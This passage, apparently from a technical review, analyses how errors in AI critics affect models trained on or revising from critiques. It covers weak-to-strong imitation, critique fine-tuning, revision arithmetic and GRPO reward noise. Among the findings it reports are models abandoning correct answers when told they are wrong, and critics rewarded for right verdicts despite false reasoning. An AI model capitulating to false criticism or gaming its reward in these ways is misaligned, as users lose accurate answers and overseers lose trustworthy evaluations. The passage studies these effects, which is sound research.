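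*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies how well a strong student can learn from a weaker supervisor's labels. One of its experiments directly compared the effects of mistakes the student could reproduce and random mistakes, though with classifiers instead of written critiques. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features in the representation, and the student could use more of them, so it was able to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. It largely did so, and ended up little more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping correct ones until the accuracy matched the supervisor's. A student trained on these became substantially more accurate than its labels.

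A third version of the experiment combined the two kinds of error by flipping some of a supervisor's labels at random. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor's labels had been before the flips, which means it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In further tests, the researchers corrupted the same number of labels in different ways, such as flipping the labels of the longest questions, a rule that students learned quickly. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with labels from an actual weak model they often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes, so stopping training early might help. When the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question, making it trivial to copy, the student recovered only 0.2% of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and a strong model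 trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% in the original tasks.

Automatic labels for the steps of a solution have systematic errors. A common way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from there several times and record how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that the label depends on the model that finishes the solution. A correct step gets a bad label if that model tends to fail later on, and a wrong step gets a good one if the model tends to correct the error. A critic trained on such labels can learn to fault correct steps because the other model tends to fail after them.

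### What critique fine-tuning did to problem-solving

Wang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that training on flawed critiques can still work. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in 2024. The questions and solutions came mostly from WebInstruct, a collection that Yue, Chen and two other researchers had extracted from educational websites and cleaned up with language models. Training on 50,000 critiques took an hour on eight processors. The table gives the model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems, which it answered without any critique.

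| What Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 37.8 |
| The raw WebInstruct solutions | 35.1 |
| WebInstruct solutions that GPT-4o had approved | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own solutions | 50.4 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1 |

One reading of these scores is that critique training works even when some critiques are wrong. About a fifth of the audited GPT-4o critiques were flawed, yet the student gained 19.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model, fell from 37.4 to 20.2 when trained to write the raw solutions, but rose to 48.6 when trained to critique the same solutions.

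The second comparison mainly shows that flawed *solutions* do little harm as input. It doesn't measure how much the flawed critiques hurt the score, because nobody trained a student on the same critiques with the errors corrected. With corrected critiques, the score might have been 58 or it might have been 65.

The student trained on critiques scored 16.7 points higher than the one trained on "verified" solutions, but only 6.7 points higher than the fairest baseline, a student that imitated GPT-4o's own solutions and scored 50.4. Wang and colleagues chose the "verified" solutions using GPT-4o's verdicts, which came from the same prompt as the critiques, so any error GPT-4o missed could put a wrong solution into that baseline's training set. Those solutions also came from weaker models than GPT-4o. Critique length explains little of the 6.7-point gap, since a student trained on shorter critiques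 still scored 55.2.

Flawed critiques plausibly do limited harm to problem-solving because they are rarely false throughout. In the published false alarm about points on a sphere, GPT-4o reasoned soundly for two paragraphs and was wrong only in its verdict, a few tokens at the end. A model that learns from this critique still learns a correct account of the geometry. The wrong verdict hardly matters if the model will only solve problems, but it matters a good deal if the model will judge solutions.

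The other reading is that critique errors harm the student, because it scored 5.1 points lower with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as its teacher. The difference doesn't look like chance, because it was about six points on each of the four larger problem sets and smaller only on the two small competition sets. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the stronger teacher's more accurate and insightful feedback.

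But the comparison changes the critiques' insight as well as their accuracy. GPT-4o may explain more, choose better methods or spot deeper faults, as well as make fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues didn't audit GPT-4o-mini's critiques, so the difference in error rates is unknown. The 5.1-point difference reflects the overall value of a better teacher, and fewer errors may account for a large or small part of it.

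Training on the weaker teacher's critiques also lowered the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which the averages don't show. The student scored 91.6 before training, 90.9 after training on GPT-4o's critiques and 84.5 after training on GPT-4o-mini's. Errors in the critiques might be responsible, but training the student to imitate the approved WebInstruct solutions lowered the score further, to 78.8, so part of the loss may come from training on unfamiliar material.

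### When the trained model judged its own solutions

Scores for solving problems don't show whether the student judges solutions well. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had the trained model critique its own solutions. In the single-pass method, the model solved a problem, criticised its solution and corrected any errors it found, all in one response. In the two-stage method, it judged each solution in a separate step and started again if the verdict was "incorrect", for up to eight attempts.

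Neither method helped on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores below depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token.

| Temperature | Direct answer | Single-pass self-critique | Two-stage self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| 0.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| 0.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 |

Wang and colleagues write that self-critique consistently did worse than direct answers. It did on MATH, but on Minerva-Math, the other problem set they tried, both self-critique methods scored slightly higher than direct answers at the highest temperature (34.3 and 34.6, against 34.1). The differences are small on both problem sets.

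Even a small loss is informative, because a critic with random errors should have produced a gain. Consider a problem that the model solves with probability q on each attempt. If the critic's errors are random, a solution that it approves is correct with probability

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b],

which is greater than q whenever a + b is less than 1. The two-stage method should therefore raise the score even with a poor critic, so long as its verdicts carry some information and new attempts are as good as the first. At a temperature of 0.1 the gain could be tiny, since the model will often repeat nearly the same solution. At 0.6 the attempts vary more, and there was still no gain. The model's verdicts on its own work were probably close to useless on the problems where they could have made a difference.

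Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes overlooked clear errors and sometimes rejected correct solutions, such as the 16 pairings in Chandra's problem, but they don't report how often. This result doesn't show that the flawed training critiques caused the mistakes, because there are other possible explanations. The model had practised on other models' solutions, and a solver that misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks its own answer. Isolating the effect of the flawed critiques would require comparing this model with one trained on clean critiques.

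### Experiments with known error rates

The cleanest test would be to corrupt a known share of expert-checked critiques, train the same student model on the original and corrupted versions, and measure its false alarms and missed errors on new solutions. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with written critiques, though several studies come close.

Rahman and colleagues kept the teacher, the student and the problems the same and changed only how they selected the critiques. In one condition, the student learned from a single critique of each solution. In the other, it learned from one that matched the majority vote over 16 critiques. To check the labels, the researchers judged 788 steps themselves without seeing the teacher's verdicts. The single critiques matched the researchers' judgments on 76% of the steps, and the majority-backed ones did on 89%.

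They then tested the students on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts have marked the first wrong step, if any. The F1 score combines a student's accuracy at finding that step in flawed solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. The student trained on single critiques scored 59.8, and the one trained on majority-backed critiques scored 65.7. Roughly halving the rate of disagreement with the researchers came with a gain of 5.9 points.

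This is the best available evidence that errors in written critiques harm the critic that learns from them. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of errors, because a critique that agrees with the majority may also be clearer or better argued. Students that learned only the verdicts on each step, without explanations, gained less from the selection, from 63.9 to 67.5. This is possibly because a majority vote on the steps also removes some false explanations, which only students that learned from explanations would have copied.

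The same study helps separate a teacher's ability from its error rate, which the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini could not do. Rahman and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one. A student trained on the smaller teacher's single verdicts scored 61.8, while a student trained on its majority-backed verdicts scored 65.1. The larger teacher's single verdicts had produced a score of 63.9, so selecting verdicts by majority more than made up for the weaker teacher.

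Systematic errors may explain another of their results. When the teacher could see the correct final answer, the student trained on its critiques scored 63.2, lower than with majority-backed critiques written without the answer. The researchers attribute this to the teacher judging steps by the outcome, approving flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that didn't. A student can learn that pattern, although the researchers didn't measure how often it occurred.

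*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tests controlled amounts of label error, but its critic scores each step instead of writing a critique. The researchers began with 30,000 human-checked solutions, half of them correct. To simulate missed errors, they replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labeled "correct". The critic's average F1 on ProcessBench was 64.3 with clean labels and 62.0 with 20% of the correct solutions replaced.

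Replacing 20% of the correct solutions makes only 10% of all labels false (3,000 of 30,000). Those 3,000 are among 18,000 flawed solutions, so b is about 17%. The scores don't fall steadily as errors are added. Most of the loss appears at the lowest error rate, and the score on the school-level problems drops by more than five points and then partly recovers, which suggests that separate training runs vary by a few points. The threshold formula predicts that this critic should become too lenient, calling a solution flawed only when p exceeds 60%. The published scores for this test combine correct and flawed solutions, so they can't confirm this prediction.

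The nearest evidence on random errors in both directions comes from ordinary classification. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels on positive and negative reviews, then trained three small or older language models on the mislabeled data.

| Model | No flipped labels | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
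| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Since a and b were equal, the threshold should have stayed at one half, and an ideal student would have lost nothing. The models lost little at 20%, but at 40% they lost between 9 and 37 points. At that rate, 1 − a − b is only 0.2, so a student needs about 25 times as many examples as with clean labels. The formula assumes plentiful data, and real training sets may have much less. Wrong critiques may also do more harm than these results suggest. The same paper cites earlier work in which the language model BERT was robust to artificial random errors but much less robust to realistic errors that depended on the text.

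*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) includes a test that flips each critique with a known probability, but the test measures the agent that the critiques help train, not a critic.

None of these experiments varies the share of misleading explanations separately from the share of wrong verdicts. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) offers indirect evidence that misleading explanations matter. The researchers trained critics by reinforcement learning and noticed that a critic can guess whether a solution is correct and be right half the time, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards many critiques with false reasoning. They then estimated each critique's quality by having the model use it to revise the solution several times and counting the correct revisions. Using this estimate in the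 reward made the model better at both critiquing and solving.

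## What does a wrong critique do to a model that revises its answers?

A wrong critique lowers a reviser's accuracy only if the reviser acts on it. Whether revision helps overall therefore depends on the critic's error rates, how many answers were correct beforehand, and how readily the reviser changes its answers.

### The arithmetic of one round

Let A be the share of answers that are correct before revision. The other 1 − A are wrong, and the critic condemns a share 1 − b of them. If r is the chance that condemning a wrong answer leads to a repair, repairs add (1 − A)(1 − b)r to the accuracy. The critic also condemns a share a of the correct answers. If d is the chance that such a false alarm leads to a harmful flip, flips subtract A·a·d. One round of revision therefore changes accuracy by

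(1 − A)(1 − b)r − A·a·d.

Suppose the critic flags 10% of correct answers as wrong and misses 20% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the reviser repairs 30% of the wrong answers the critic flags (r = 0.3) and spoils 30% of the correct answers it flags (d = 0.3). Out of 1,000 answers from a solver with 80% accuracy, 200 are wrong. The critic flags 160 of these, and the reviser repairs 48. The critic also flags 80 of the 800 correct answers, and the reviser spoils 24. The round produces a net gain of 24 correct answers, which raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

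If the solver's accuracy is 95%, the same critic and reviser lower it by 1.65 points. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong. The critic flags 40 of these, and the reviser fixes 12. But the critic also flags 95 correct answers, and the reviser makes about 28 of them wrong. Revision lowers accuracy when the solver's accuracy is above 89%. A more accurate solver needs a critic with a lower false-alarm rate. For revision to help, that rate would have to be below 4.2% for a solver at 95% and below 0.8% for a solver at 99%.

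The table shows the formula's results for this critic and for two that Kong and colleagues tested on hard proofs, with r and d still at 0.3.

| Critic | a | b | Change at 50% accuracy | At 80% | At 95% | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 20% | +10.5 | +2.4 | −1.65 | 89% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | +7.8 | −0.7 | −4.9 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | +5.1 | +1.4 | −0.5 | 91% |

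GPT-5.5 catches far more errors than Claude Opus 4.8, which makes it the more useful critic for a weak solver. But once the solver is right more than about 67% of the time, Opus is the better critic, because it raises few false alarms and that matters more than the errors it misses.

Setting r equal to d favors revision. A question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so replacing the right answer always makes the model wrong, but replacing a wrong answer may just give another wrong one. Suppose the model changes 30% of the answers that are judged wrong, but only half of its replacements for answers that really are wrong are right. Then r is 0.15 while d is still 0.3, and the round at 80% accuracy produces no net gain.

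Equivalently, revision raises accuracy only if the critic's precision, the share of the solutions it calls wrong that are actually wrong, exceeds d/(r + d). This threshold is one half when r equals d and two thirds when r is half of d.

More rounds of revision don't necessarily help. If the rates in the example stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move towards the break-even point of 89%, whether it started above or below that. A solver that started at 95% would fall to 93.4% after one round and 92.1% after two. In practice the rates change, since the errors that remain after a few rounds are usually the hard ones, and a critic that makes a systematic error will keep repeating the same wrong critique.

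The formula also assumes that the reviser leaves approved answers alone, which is only roughly true. Misleading explanations make repairs less likely, but the formula includes this effect in r instead of showing it separately.

### A chemistry model that gives in

Few studies measure repairs and harmful flips separately. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues did so in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from the molecules that go into it. A program counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the product recorded in the dataset.

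Before training, the model got 1.2% of 5,000 test reactions right. Training then had three stages:

- **Teacher imitation.** Kimi K3, a much larger model, wrote explanations of 40,000 reactions with the recorded products in view. The small model learned to reproduce the explanations and products, and its accuracy rose to 31.0%.
- **Rejection sampling.** The model attempted each training reaction eight times, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that were correct. Accuracy rose to 38.9%.
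- **Preference optimisation.** For each reaction with mixed results over 16 new attempts, the researchers paired a correct attempt with the wrong attempt whose product looked most like the right one. Training made the correct attempt more probable relative to the wrong one, and accuracy reached 42.8%.

None of these stages involved critiques. The researchers then tested how the model reacted to feedback that did not depend on whether its answer was right. After each first answer, they sent a second message. In one version, they told the model that its answer was incorrect and asked it to find the error in its reasoning. In others, they said that an evaluator had marked the answer wrong, hinted at a possible problem, or neutrally asked for a review.

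Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, followed by the share of wrong answers that it corrected. For comparison, the last row shows results when the model solved the problem again without seeing any message or its earlier answer.

| Second message | After teacher imitation | After rejection sampling | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
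| Neutral review | 5.7% / 1.3% | 3.2% / 1.1% | 3.6% / 1.8% |
| "There may be an issue" | 10.6% / 2.8% | 7.8% / 2.9% | 11.7% / 3.9% |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | 26.6% / 5.2% | 19.9% / 5.6% | 30.1% / 5.8% |
| The answer is incorrect | 31.0% / 6.3% | 21.5% / 6.0% | 32.3% / 6.4% |
| None (fresh attempt) | 41.8% / 17.2% | 28.0% / 17.7% | 25.1% / 17.4% |

When told that its answer was wrong, the model abandoned between 21.5% and 32.3% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The message acts like a critic that judges every answer wrong, with a = 1 and b = 0. After preference optimisation, 41.6% of the model's first answers in this test were correct. Changing correct answers to wrong ones lowered accuracy by 13.4 points and fixing wrong ones raised it by 3.7, so accuracy fell to 31.9%.

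Compared with a neutral review, the message lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after teacher imitation, 4.1 after rejection sampling and 9.2 after preference optimisation. Aneesh and colleagues take this to mean that the model became more fragile. They argue that having more correct answers to lose doesn't fully explain the larger drop, because the drop also grew as a share of the model's accuracy, from 13% to 22%.

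Wrong critiques lowered accuracy, relative to the model's first answers, by 4.4 points after teacher imitation and 9.7 points after preference optimisation. Nearly all of that increase comes from the model's higher accuracy. As accuracy rises, the model has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. The loss therefore grows as a share of accuracy even if the model flips right answers to wrong, and wrong answers to right, at the same rates as before. If the final model had kept the flip rates from the teacher-imitation stage, it would still have lost 9.2 points.

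However, preference optimisation undid an improvement from rejection sampling, which had cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 31.0% to 21.5%. With preference optimisation, the share rose to 32.3%. The study doesn't establish why, and the researchers trained each version only once, so another run might have given a different result.

Solving the problem again from scratch repaired about 17% of wrong answers, nearly three times as many as the message telling the model its answer was wrong. For the final model, a critic's "wrong" verdicts would have to be correct 83% of the time before revision improved accuracy, but only 59% of the time if the model started again instead. With an unreliable critic, it would be better to discard the rejected answer and have the model try again than to show it the answer and call it wrong.

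The final model's repair rate was about a fifth of its harmful flip rate, close to the 17% chance that a fresh attempt succeeds where the first one failed. A model would produce about this ratio if it gave up right and wrong answers equally often and replaced them with answers not much better than new guesses. The final model may have done this, but the figures can't confirm it because they don't include changes from one wrong answer to another.

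The test was hard for the model because the software removed its earlier reasoning from the conversation, so it could see its previous answer but not the steps it was supposed to check. The teacher's explanations it had learned from also rarely showed anyone changing course, with only 11% containing a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". All of the model's own solutions contained such a phrase before training, but only 13% did after it learned to imitate the teacher. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that it never learned when and how to revise. They didn't report the same feedback test on the untrained model, which had hardly any correct answers to abandon, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training caused the behaviour.

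### Flipped verdicts and false diagnoses

The messages in the chemistry study gave no reasons. Critiques usually do, and a reviser might be able to check those reasons. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reinforcement-learning method that uses written feedback on failed problems. They then gave the trained models one round of written feedback on questions from eight collections covering mathematics, science and general reasoning, and compared sound feedback with two deliberately corrupted versions.

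| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answer only) | 46.3 | 68.4 |
| Verdict only | 47.3 | 69.1 |
| Full diagnosis and advice | 51.7 | 72.1 |
| Written to fit a flipped verdict | 43.8 | 66.2 |
| Corrupted diagnosis | 44.8 | 67.0 |

Sound feedback raised the average score by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.7 for Qwen3-4B. Feedback based on flipped verdicts, which labels correct answers wrong and wrong ones correct, lowered it by 2.5 and 2.2 points, respectively.

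The corrupted diagnoses come close to isolating the effect of misleading explanations, unlike the imitation experiments in the previous section. Models given only a verdict improved by about a point. Models given a corrupted diagnosis scored 2.5 and 2.1 points lower than those given only a verdict, and lower than if they had never revised. If the verdicts in this condition were still correct, as its name suggests, the false reasons more than cancelled the benefit of the correct verdicts.

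These losses are much smaller than the chemistry model's, and the instructions may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues told the model to solve the problem again from scratch and to use the feedback "only as hints". Their prompt left out the earlier solution, except for any lines quoted in the feedback, so false feedback could do harm only by misleading a new attempt. The chemistry model had its old answer in its context and was told to give a different one.

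The scores suggest that revision would leave accuracy unchanged, on average, if about 69% of the feedback was flipped for Qwen2.5-7B, or 63% for Qwen3-4B. This rough estimate assumes that the rest of the feedback is sound, that the flipped feedback fits a flipped verdict, and that the effects average out. It is optimistic because the sound feedback was apparently based on knowledge of which answers were correct, which a critic normally doesn't have. A real critic's mistakes also tend to fall on problems that confuse the reviser too.

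Training a model to use feedback did not make it easier to mislead in these tests. Li and colleagues also tested models trained with ordinary GRPO, which had never seen feedback in training, and flipped verdicts lowered their scores by 1.9 and 2.5 points, about as much as for the feedback-trained models. The placement of the feedback may matter a little. A version of their model that received feedback as plain text in the prompt, instead of in a fixed slot at the start of its reasoning, lost 3.3 and 2.9 points. But scores under flipped verdicts varied by about a point between runs, so this difference could be chance.

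A small test on stronger models suggests that telling a model it was wrong causes many of the harmful flips by itself. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) asked models cause-and-effect questions in which a correlation suggests the wrong conclusion. A second model then criticised the reasoning, for example by pointing out a common cause missing from the answer. When the critiques included the statement "you were incorrect", GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 changed 10% to 31% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Critiques without that statement, written by a critic that didn't know the right answer, caused no harmful flips in about 300 tests.

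Zero flips in 300 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would still be a large improvement. If d is that low, even a critic that raises many false alarms does little damage. However, the model also repairs fewer wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 90.5% of its wrong answers in the main experiment, where the critique used the benchmark's own explanation and told the model that it had erred, but only 55.9% in the test without those aids. Both results come from a benchmark built around one type of mistake, so leaving out the verdict might not bring the same benefit in critiques of proofs or programs.

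### What bad feedback does during training

Li and colleagues' method also uses feedback in training, and they varied which model wrote that feedback. The table gives the average scores of the trained models when they answered without feedback.

| Source of feedback in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback loop | 39.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 | 61.3 |
| The model's own untrained version | not tested | 65.6 |
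| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 68.4 |

Qwen3-4B scored the same with feedback from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B as with no feedback, and seven points higher with feedback from GPT-4o. Qwen3-1.7B's feedback did help the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, by nearly four points. Perhaps Qwen3-1.7B could explain the problems that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong but could offer little help with those that Qwen3-4B got wrong. Nobody measured how often each feedback model was wrong, so the table compares feedback of different overall quality rather than different error rates.

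Poor feedback did no harm to Qwen3-4B, probably because of how the method selects what the model learns from. For each problem, the solver makes eight attempts, and a program checks the final answers against an answer key. If some attempts succeed and others fail, GRPO compares them in the usual way, without feedback. If all eight succeed, the method skips the problem. If all eight fail, the feedback model describes the main mistake and suggests a remedy, and the solver makes eight new attempts. The method allows up to two such rounds of feedback.

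The program then checks the new attempts too. If only some succeed, ordinary GRPO training follows. If all eight succeed, GRPO has nothing to compare within the group, so the method contrasts them with the eight earlier failures. If all eight fail again after the last round, the model learns nothing from that problem. Training never rewards the feedback text or teaches the model to reproduce it. A false diagnosis that leads to wrong answers therefore wastes computing time, but training doesn't reinforce those answers. If an attempt succeeds despite a false diagnosis, training rewards the model for not being misled.

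The check covers only the final answer and its format, so an attempt that follows bad advice and reaches the right answer by luck still earns full reward. The method also gives feedback only after eight failures, which matters more for false alarms because the model almost never sees a correct answer judged wrong during training. Li and colleagues tried flipped verdicts only on finished models, so their results don't show what a model would learn from training on such verdicts.

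Poor feedback did appear to harm other training methods tested on Qwen3-4B. Ordinary GRPO without feedback reached 61.2. Three methods that use feedback reached 61.5, 62.8 and 63.7 when GPT-4o supplied it, but only 57.9, 58.4 and 58.2 when Qwen3-1.7B did. One of the three is the critique-prediction method of Song and colleagues. Another trains the model to answer as it would after reading the feedback. In both, false statements can influence training more directly than they can when a check passes only correct answers. These methods also use feedback on more than just the problems where every attempt failed, which may have exposed the model to more false alarms.

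*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment on the amount of bad feedback. Its model, which had 220 million parameters and was very small by current standards, turned school-level word problems into equations. A critic pointed out faults in short standard phrases, such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect." For training, the researchers used an "oracle" critic that knew the right equation. They then replaced a growing share of its feedback with random feedback, first during training and, in a separate test, when the finished model was in use.

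When less than 50% of the feedback during training was random, the results didn't differ significantly from training with the perfect critic. When more than 75% was random, the model learned to ignore feedback altogether, and it made no difference whether the feedback after training came from a perfect or an ordinary critic.

The training objective helps explain this. The model learned to write the correct equation z from the problem x, a faulty equation z′ and the feedback f, by minimising −log P(z | x, z′, f). The target was always correct, even when the feedback was random, so bad feedback never taught the model a wrong equation. It did affect how much the model learned to rely on feedback. Using feedback makes the target easier to predict if the feedback is usually informative, but if it is mostly random, the model does better to rely on the problem alone.

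Random feedback did far more harm when the model had trained with the perfect critic and encountered errors only after training. The model wrote 66.0% of the equations correctly with perfect feedback and 47.2% with feedback from an ordinary trained critic. When a quarter of the perfect critic's feedback was random, the model did worse than with the ordinary critic, and when more than half was random, the feedback did significant harm. Paul and colleagues explain that the model had learned to trust its critic.

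The drop at 25% is steeper than averaging can explain. If three quarters of the problems had kept the 66.0% success rate and the rest had all failed, the score would still have been 49.5%. A likely reason is that errors accumulate over rounds, since the model could consult the perfect critic up to three times per problem. With a 25% chance of random feedback each time, 58% of problems that go through all three rounds receive at least one random message.

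### Gains from wrong feedback, and resistance to good feedback

Some studies seem to contradict this. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) let models attempt each problem 20 times, and the models could see all their earlier attempts and feedback. In one experiment, they told the model after every attempt that its answer was incorrect, and in another that it was correct. They report that under constant "incorrect" feedback, accuracy fell at first but then recovered and improved.

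| Feedback after every attempt | GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | o4-mini, AIME 2025 | GPT-5 mini, GPQA Diamond | o4-mini, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| The model's own, with voting | 91.1 | 88.9 | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| Always "incorrect", with voting | 89.7 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 77.8 |

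Tu and colleagues suggest that constant criticism makes a model re-examine its work, whereas constant approval makes it overconfident. Scores on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, fit this explanation. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, GPT-5 mini scored the same under both kinds of feedback, and o4-mini did better with constant approval.

The table is also weak evidence that the false alarms were harmless, because each score is the best of the 20 rounds. A model that started well and then got steadily worse would keep its first-round score, so this measure can hide most of the damage. Even so, constant "incorrect" feedback did worse than the model's own feedback in all four comparisons. When the researchers instead took a majority vote over several attempts, it did better in one of the four, by about five questions.

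The improvement over the rounds can be explained by repeated attempts, without assuming that false criticism helps. A message that never changes carries no information, and a capable model that can see the whole history may notice this, but the message still gives it a reason to try again. Voting over repeated attempts often improves accuracy even without feedback. In the chemistry study, a vote over nine independent attempts raised the final model's accuracy from 41.6% to 54.0%.

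In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were generally less harmful. Bad critiques are less dangerous in this task than in maths. Many of the first replies were poor, so revision could do little damage, and a reply can become less harmful in many ways. A critique that overstates the harm still steers the model towards a less harmful reply, whereas one that invents an error in a correct calculation steers it towards a wrong answer.

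Models can also fail to benefit from good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave models feedback from a critic that had access to a nearly complete correct solution, but the models still left many of their errors uncorrected. Paul and colleagues read through 100 of their model's problems and found some in which the critic had correctly identified the fault but the model still wrote a wrong equation.

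In response to the same message, the chemistry model repaired 6% of its wrong answers and abandoned up to 32% of its correct ones. Repairing an answer is harder than abandoning it, because the model must not only accept that the answer is wrong but also find the right one, which it has already failed to do once. A low repair rate therefore doesn't prove that a model resists critiques, and a model that does resist correct critiques may still give in to wrong ones.

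Some of the disagreement comes from which answers the researchers criticise. If they criticise only wrong answers, they can measure r but not harmful flips. In Chang and Geng's main results, GPT-5.2 corrected about 25% of its wrong answers when asked "Are you sure?". They also report that this kind of prompt made it abandon 20% of its correct answers. Because GPT-5.2 had answered 96.3% of the questions correctly, asking this after every answer would gain about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy and lose about 19. Methods such as ReCrit train models specifically against harmful flips, and a test that includes only wrong answers could not show whether they work.

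## What happens when a critic's wrong verdict becomes a reward?

When a critic's verdict serves as a reward, training uses only a number, usually 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". Random errors in that number mostly slow learning, whereas systematic errors can change what the model learns.

### One wrong verdict among eight

GRPO scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for its group. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right four times. With accurate verdicts, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct answer scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1. If the critic marks one of the correct answers as wrong, only three answers get a reward of 1. The mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, so the mismarked answer scores (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77, the same as the wrong answers.

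If all eight answers are correct, accurate verdicts give them equal rewards and scores of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. If the critic instead marks one of them wrong, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. That answer then scores −2.65, and the other seven each score +0.38.

| Correct answers out of eight | Score of one correct answer, judged accurately | Its score if the critic condemns it | Score of each other correct answer |
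|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0 | – |
| 4 | +1 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

False alarms can penalize correct answers most heavily on questions the model already solves. On a question it rarely solves, a false alarm removes the reward for the one correct answer it could have learned from.

As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers. If a critic wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random, about a third of all-correct groups of eight (1 − 0.95⁸) will contain at least one wrongly rejected answer. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy rose under GRPO, most scores shrank towards zero while the few rejected answers received increasingly negative scores. When the solver is already good, many of those rejections may be wrong.

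A score of −2.65 often has less effect than its size suggests, because the eight scores add up to zero. Where the rejected solution has the same steps as the other seven, their scores largely cancel its effect. Training then mainly discourages whatever was distinctive about the rejected solution. Random false alarms discourage something different each time, but the effect accumulates if the critic always objects to the same thing.

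The exact scores depend on the software. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which studies the effect of adding artificial zero-reward answers to an all-correct group, uses a slightly different standard deviation that would give −2.47 instead of −2.65. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) runs its experiments with a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The wrongly rejected answer then scores −0.875 in the all-correct group and −0.375 in the half-correct one, so the penalty is still larger on the solved question.

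Missed errors have the opposite effect. If all eight answers are wrong and the critic approves one, that answer scores +2.65. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this score grows without limit as rewarded answers become rarer.

### When random errors slow learning and when they reverse it

If errors are random, correct answers earn an average reward of 1 − a and wrong ones earn b. The gap between these rewards is 1 − a − b, the same factor that determined how many examples a student needs when it imitates critiques. With a = 10% and b = 20%, the gap is 0.7, compared with 1 when there are no errors. The gap is zero when a + b = 1, and wrong answers earn more than correct ones when a + b is greater than 1.

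Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes over time as

dp/dt = −η · (1 − a − b)/σ · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only the factor 1 − a − b can change the sign. As long as it is positive, p falls towards zero, and the errors affect how long this takes but not where it ends.

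The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. A test suite judged each attempt, and they flipped its verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first try. The table gives averages over five runs.

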